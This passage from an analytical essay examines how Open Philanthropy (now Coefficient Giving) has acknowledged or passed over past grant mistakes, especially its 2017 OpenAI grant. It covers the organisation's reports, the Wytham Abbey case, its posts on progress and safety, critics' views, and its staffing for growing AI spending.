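He also thought Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI. Its grants in that area grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff only doubled. Luke Muehlhauser had made a similar admission about his own team in October 2023, in *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell, Schukraft and colleagues, 2023), a question-and-answer session with forum users about a hiring round. He had held back from hiring because his strategy for AI governance kept changing and new recruits might have lost their jobs. He called this a mistake and wished he had started expanding the team by 2021.

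A year later, Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical research on AI safety in 2024. He thought this was too slow, and said it happened because the organisation had struggled to hire senior people, had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and had been slow to notice that better AI systems were making safety research more productive. He also thought it had probably waited too long to hire staff for information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft. In the letter Coefficient Giving published in March 2026, he added that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

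Neither of those two reports mentions the OpenAI grant, nor does the 2026 letter. The report for 2024 mentions OpenAI as a user of tests that Open Philanthropy had funded, as a company whose models were nearing a danger threshold for biological weapons, and in the title of a staff member's post that called some of OpenAI's safety tests unclear. Berger's remark about disappointing technical grants is the closest he came to criticizing the early AI work. But he named no grants, and a disappointing grant is one that achieved little, whereas critics say the OpenAI grant did harm.

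Almost all the mistakes in these reports are failures to do enough, which Open Philanthropy can fix by giving more money sooner or hiring more people. An organisation that plans to grow can easily admit such mistakes. The admissions may still be sincere, and the delay on lead may have harmed children, but these cases are little evidence of how Open Philanthropy would treat a grant it should not have made.

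Berger was willing to speculate about what would have happened without Open Philanthropy when the answer favoured it. He wrote in the report for 2023 that without its efforts to build the field, fewer people with AI experience would have been able to help, and policymakers would have been slower to act. Both claims are plausible, but he offered no more evidence for them than critics offer for their claim that the organisation's endorsement sent people to OpenAI.

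### The Wytham Abbey grant as a comparison

Wytham Abbey is the only case in these reports where Berger admitted that he should have tried to stop a grant. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the manor house so that workshops, retreats and conferences could be held there without the cost and trouble of hiring private venues. At the time, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX was promising huge sums to the same causes. Money seemed plentiful, so Open Philanthropy set a lower standard for such grants. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy raised the standard, and the purchase would no longer have met it.

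Berger did not count that as the mistake. He argued that if expected funding falls by half and all of a funder's old grants still look good, the funder was spending too cautiously. He regretted how he had judged the risk of the purchase. As co-chief executive, he had concluded that it posed no great risk to Open Philanthropy itself, so he had not thought it his place to object. He had overlooked the risk to everyone else associated with effective altruism, for whom the "effective altruist castle" became an embarrassment.

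Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures, the charity that received the building, had agreed beforehand that Open Philanthropy would ask for a sale if the venue was not cost-effective. It made that request shortly before Berger published his report. Berger wanted a higher standard for spending that might look "profligate or irresponsible" and so harm the wider community, but he still wanted to make large bets that could fail in embarrassing ways.

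In a few paragraphs, Berger distinguished a reasonable decision from a good result, admitted a side effect on people outside the organisation and named a change, without giving up hits-based giving. An account of the OpenAI grant would need more evidence and more space, but Open Philanthropy has already shown the kind of candour it would need.

Some things did make the admission easier. Effective Ventures could sell a house, but nobody could recover money that OpenAI had spent on research. Newspapers had made the damage from the purchase obvious, while any effect of the grant on the pace of AI is invisible. Berger was also admitting his own error. He may have none to admit over OpenAI, because Holden Karnofsky was in charge in 2017. As chief executive, Berger could still say whether the organisation would make such a grant again.

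The standard that came out of Wytham Abbey is about how spending looks, so it would probably not have stopped the OpenAI grant. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with famous founders who talked about safety, and although some critics objected, few outsiders would have found a donation to it extravagant. To catch a grant like this, staff would have to estimate how much it might speed up AI, even when the applicant looked responsible.

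### Berger and Oehlsen on progress and safety

In autumn 2025, Berger and Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president, explained in two posts why the organisation funds work both to advance technology and to make it safer. These posts come closer to addressing acceleration than the annual reports do.

In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen argue that safety usually helps progress. Their example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which provoked a public backlash against building new American reactors. Better safety might have allowed the industry to grow. They accept that the two aims sometimes conflict, for instance when competition pushes companies to release risky products or when nobody can know what a discovery will make possible.

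One such conflict arises in Open Philanthropy's funding of metascience, the study of how to fund and conduct science better. Better biology should produce new medicines, but it might also make it easier to engineer a pandemic. Open Philanthropy therefore decided to spend about 20% of its metascience money on work that should reduce biological risks, and believes this is enough to make the whole portfolio good for biosecurity.

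That belief is correct only if each dollar spent on the safer work removes more than four times as much risk as a dollar of ordinary metascience adds. In a portfolio of $10 million, $8 million would go to ordinary metascience and $2 million to the safer work. If each ordinary million adds one unit of risk, the $8 million adds eight units, so each million spent on the safer work has to remove more than four. Berger and Oehlsen don't publish an estimate of this ratio, but they acknowledge a harmful side effect and state what share of the budget is meant to cancel it.

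Neither post describes a similar rule for grants that might speed up AI. Open Philanthropy could argue that it doesn't need one, since most of its AI money goes to reducing risk and the benefit could easily outweigh the harm from one $30 million grant. That may well be true of the programme as a whole, but it wouldn't help staff decide whether to recommend another grant like the one to OpenAI, because a programme can do a lot of good and still include grants that make it worse.

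Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy is very small compared with the AI industry. This supports the view that its money can hardly change the pace of AI today, but it is weaker support for the same view about 2017, when $10 million a year was a large part of OpenAI's income.

They also describe grants that could speed up AI development. Open Philanthropy has funded research and advocacy on high-skilled immigration, partly so that the United States and other democracies can attract the best AI researchers. If a researcher would otherwise have done the same work in another country, the move changes who benefits from the work more than how soon it happens. If the researcher becomes more productive in San Francisco, AI development speeds up. In the second post, Berger and Oehlsen write that it is very important for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries.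 People who believe this will sometimes have to choose between protecting that advantage and limiting the pace of AI development, and the post gives no rule for choosing.

The second post, Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, includes a short history of Open Philanthropy's early work on AI. In it, they recall that the organisation supported academic research, set up institutions to study policy and helped to train people, but they leave out the OpenAI grant.

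Their history does quote a passage that Muehlhauser wrote in 2020, the year the OpenAI grant's term ended. He left open whether speeding up AI in general would improve the chances of a good outcome, perhaps because a growing economy makes politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, or increase the risk of catastrophe by leaving less time to develop and test solutions.

The passage offers an explanation for why the 2017 grant page doesn't discuss acceleration. If staff did not know whether acceleration was good or bad, they had no obvious reason to list it as a drawback. But the case for a $30 million grant should discuss an effect that might be very good or very bad, even if the author can't say which. The organisation's leaders have since moved towards the view that acceleration is bad. Karnofsky has agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, and Berger and Oehlsen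 now think the market invests too much in capabilities and too little in safety. They do not discuss what that implies for the money given to OpenAI.

A third post, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), appealed to other donors. Klemin (2025), in *Open Philanthropy Update*, attributes it to Berger and the director of partnerships, Liz Givens. They repeated that the organisation had been slow to expand technical safety work, and hoped that other funders would correct its blind spots. They presented Epoch AI as a success and named several admirers of its work. Two of these, Nat Friedman and Dwarkesh Patel, had backed Mechanize, but the post does not mention the company. An appeal for money need not list every failure, but one example of a grant that went wrong, and what staff made of it, would help donors decide whether to trust Open Philanthropy's advice.

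### Which changes followed from a past grant

The table lists changes at Open Philanthropy since 2022 that could affect how it chooses or oversees AI grants, with the reason its leaders, its staff or Good Ventures gave for each.

| Date | Change | Reason given | Past grant cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| After November 2022 | A higher standard for grants on catastrophic risks | To avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some funding in the FTX years | None by name |
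| By October 2023 | Karnofsky no longer approves grants or manages the AI teams | He was working on independent projects | None |
| March 2024 | A higher standard for spending that could look extravagant | Harm to the reputations of people who had no part in the decision | Wytham Abbey |
| 2024 | Good Ventures leaves several small areas | Its leaders' limited time and energy | None by name |
| 2025 | Faster approval for technical safety grants | To let the team move more quickly | None |
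| Autumn 2025 (announced) | About 20% of metascience money goes to work that helps biosecurity | Scientific progress could make engineered pandemics more likely | None |
| October 2025 | The AI programme gets a new name | To correct the belief that Open Philanthropy opposes AI development | None |
| By May 2026 | More effort goes into starting new organisations | Applicants were not filling important gaps | None |

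Open Philanthropy cited a particular grant only when explaining the March 2024 change, and that grant had nothing to do with AI. Some of the other changes might still have reduced the risk of repeating the OpenAI grant. For example, Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, withdrew from approvals and so no longer had a say in AI grants. But staff attributed his withdrawal to his new work on safety policies for AI companies, not to anything that had happened at OpenAI.

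When Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI, its *AI Program Update* (2025) said some people wrongly thought the organisation was against AI or technology in general. The same update said the organisation was "not changing how we prioritize and evaluate grantmaking opportunities".

A rule about acceleration would have the most practical effect in Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals, because applicants learn from them what the funder wants. In 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. By the end of 2024 it had spent roughly $25 million on such tests, and Berger was pleased that OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and British governments were already using some of them. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited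 proposals for better tests of capabilities and, separately, for technical safety research. The safety request covered 21 research areas, and Open Philanthropy said it was meant to make AI systems more trustworthy and aligned "even as they become more capable".

The argument for funding tests is that companies can't fully predict a model's abilities before building it. Berger and Oehlsen warn that without good tests, a dangerous ability might be discovered only when thousands or millions of people are already using the model. As with FrontierMath, a test can also give developers a target, which is a more serious problem for some tests than others. A high score on a test of knowledge useful for making a pathogen does little to sell a model and gives the company a reason to add safeguards, while a high score on general office work or programming is worth a lot of money. Conditions on a grant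 would therefore matter most for tests of commercially useful skills. A funder could, for example, require the grantee to tell it which companies have bought access.

Theorem, a safety grantee, began as a research non-profit with Open Philanthropy's support and is now a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. It uses AI to check mathematically that computer code does what it should. Open Philanthropy lists it among its successes. Code that people can trust improves safety, but it also makes AI systems that write code more useful to businesses, which may increase demand for them. Theorem is a very different case from OpenAI because it does not build the most advanced models, but it shows that some of the work Open Philanthropy supports can still advance both safety and capabilities.

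The technical safety team more than tripled its giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, helped by the faster approval process. Berger wrote in the 2026 letter that other teams were considering something similar, and that he wanted shorter investigations for lower-risk grants. This is sensible if staff count the chance of speeding up AI as a risk when they sort the grants. If they count only the chance of wasting money, a potentially harmful grant could get a shorter investigation.

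### Habryka's criticism

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong through Lightcone Infrastructure, has made nearly the opposite criticism of Open Philanthropy to that made by people who object to the OpenAI grant. On a podcast, he argued that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, a good project could after that get funding only if its reputational risk was obviously low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

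He has an interest in the matter because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone's work other than LessWrong, including a project meant to bring in new donors. The podcast's hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode. It declined but sent a written response, which they read aloud at the end.

Beyond his complaint about caution, Habryka said he currently thought the overall effect of Open Philanthropy's actions was bad, even leaving aside the limits set by Good Ventures, though he was much less confident of that part. He guessed that the organisation would probably have been good for the world if Karnofsky had stayed in charge. That view is hard to combine with criticism of the OpenAI grant, because Karnofsky was the person most responsible for it.

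Berger and Moskovitz had already answered some of this on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, after Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it. He confirmed that staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that took up much of Good Ventures' attention. Moskovitz called the word "reputation" too narrow. He said his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money, and that he felt responsible for what grantees did. But he accepted that his decisions had unintentionally discouraged some people, and said he would try to reduce the effect.

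In October 2025 the situation improved a little for Berger's side of the dispute, when Good Ventures was again willing to consider grants for work on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern, and for a wider range of conservative work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy played down the change because by then it could take such proposals to other donors.

In the part of the exchange most relevant to the OpenAI grant, Moskovitz explained why he would not go through his decisions one by one. He wrote that people would use any further information to attack him, and that he would "choose to be less legible instead". He later clarified that he meant attacks from within effective altruism, where people want to argue about where he draws every line. Few private donors would have spent hours answering strangers' questions as he did, and it is easy to see why he tired of it. But these critics are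 also the people most likely to read an account of the OpenAI grant closely enough to find errors in it. If detailed explanations mainly bring him more criticism, he has a reason to avoid one however good or bad the grant was, so his reticence isn't evidence that he regrets it. When he replied in September 2026 to the allegation about Anthropic shares, he addressed who owned them but not the pace of AI.

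### A billion dollars and too few grantmakers

In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year. By May, one of its team leaders, appealing for job applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026, and more from dozens of other donors. The $1 billion is roughly what Coefficient Giving directed to all its causes in 2025.

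Open Philanthropy did not have enough staff to spend the money it had. The team leader expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Each unfilled position would usually leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. The OpenAI grant, which Open Philanthropy once thought large enough to need a special explanation, is now about the amount a new grantmaker might recommend in a first year.

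Some readers doubted that the shortage was real. One named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The team leader replied that such groups may be waiting for a decision, may want to rely less on one funder, or may have good uses for more money that still fall short of Coefficient Giving's standard. Another commenter said the OpenAI grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", and that public reflection on what had gone wrong would improve AI grantmaking more than recruiting more talented people would.

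The shortage gives Coefficient Giving a reason not to review old grants. A grantmaker who handles $30 million to $100 million in a 50-week working year would delay between $2.4 million and $8 million of new grants by spending four weeks reviewing the OpenAI grant. If AI is advancing as fast as Berger now believes, even a short delay could do harm. But the grants would still be made, and they would come to less than 1% of the year's planned AI spending. The review would be worth the delay if it even slightly improved the choice of the remaining 99%.

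The reviewer also doesn't have to be a grantmaker. In 2025 Open Philanthropy commissioned a case study of how campaigns for farm animals had developed and what they had achieved, and Klemin announced that staff had written about the findings. It could also commission a study of the OpenAI grant, and an outside historian would have less reason to protect anyone. It would be better to start soon, because Karnofsky has left, as have Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson, who led the early grants for alignment research. By March 2025 only Berger and Oehlsen remained from the leadership team of a year before.

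Such reviews are more important now because Coefficient Giving's staff increasingly look for a gap, decide what kind of organisation would fill it and recruit someone to start it. The projects they have in mind include a public scorecard for AI companies and new groups of independent auditors, which seem unlikely to speed up AI. But a funder that creates an organisation can hardly say it would have existed anyway. Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". For a group whose founder Coefficient Giving found and whose first year it paid for, the figure might be closer to 100%, and the funder would deserve far more of the credit or blame for what the group did.

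In the advertisement, the team leader told applicants they would benefit from more than a decade of watching what the organisation's AI grants did or did not achieve, with access to private information about the grantees. The staff may therefore have learned a lot from the OpenAI grant without publishing it. Berger wrote in 2025 that grantmakers still record predictions about their grants. With hundreds of grants, Coefficient Giving could publish how often those predictions came true without identifying any grantee. It could also add a question to the form about how likely the grant is to make powerful AI arrive sooner, and report the answers in the same way.
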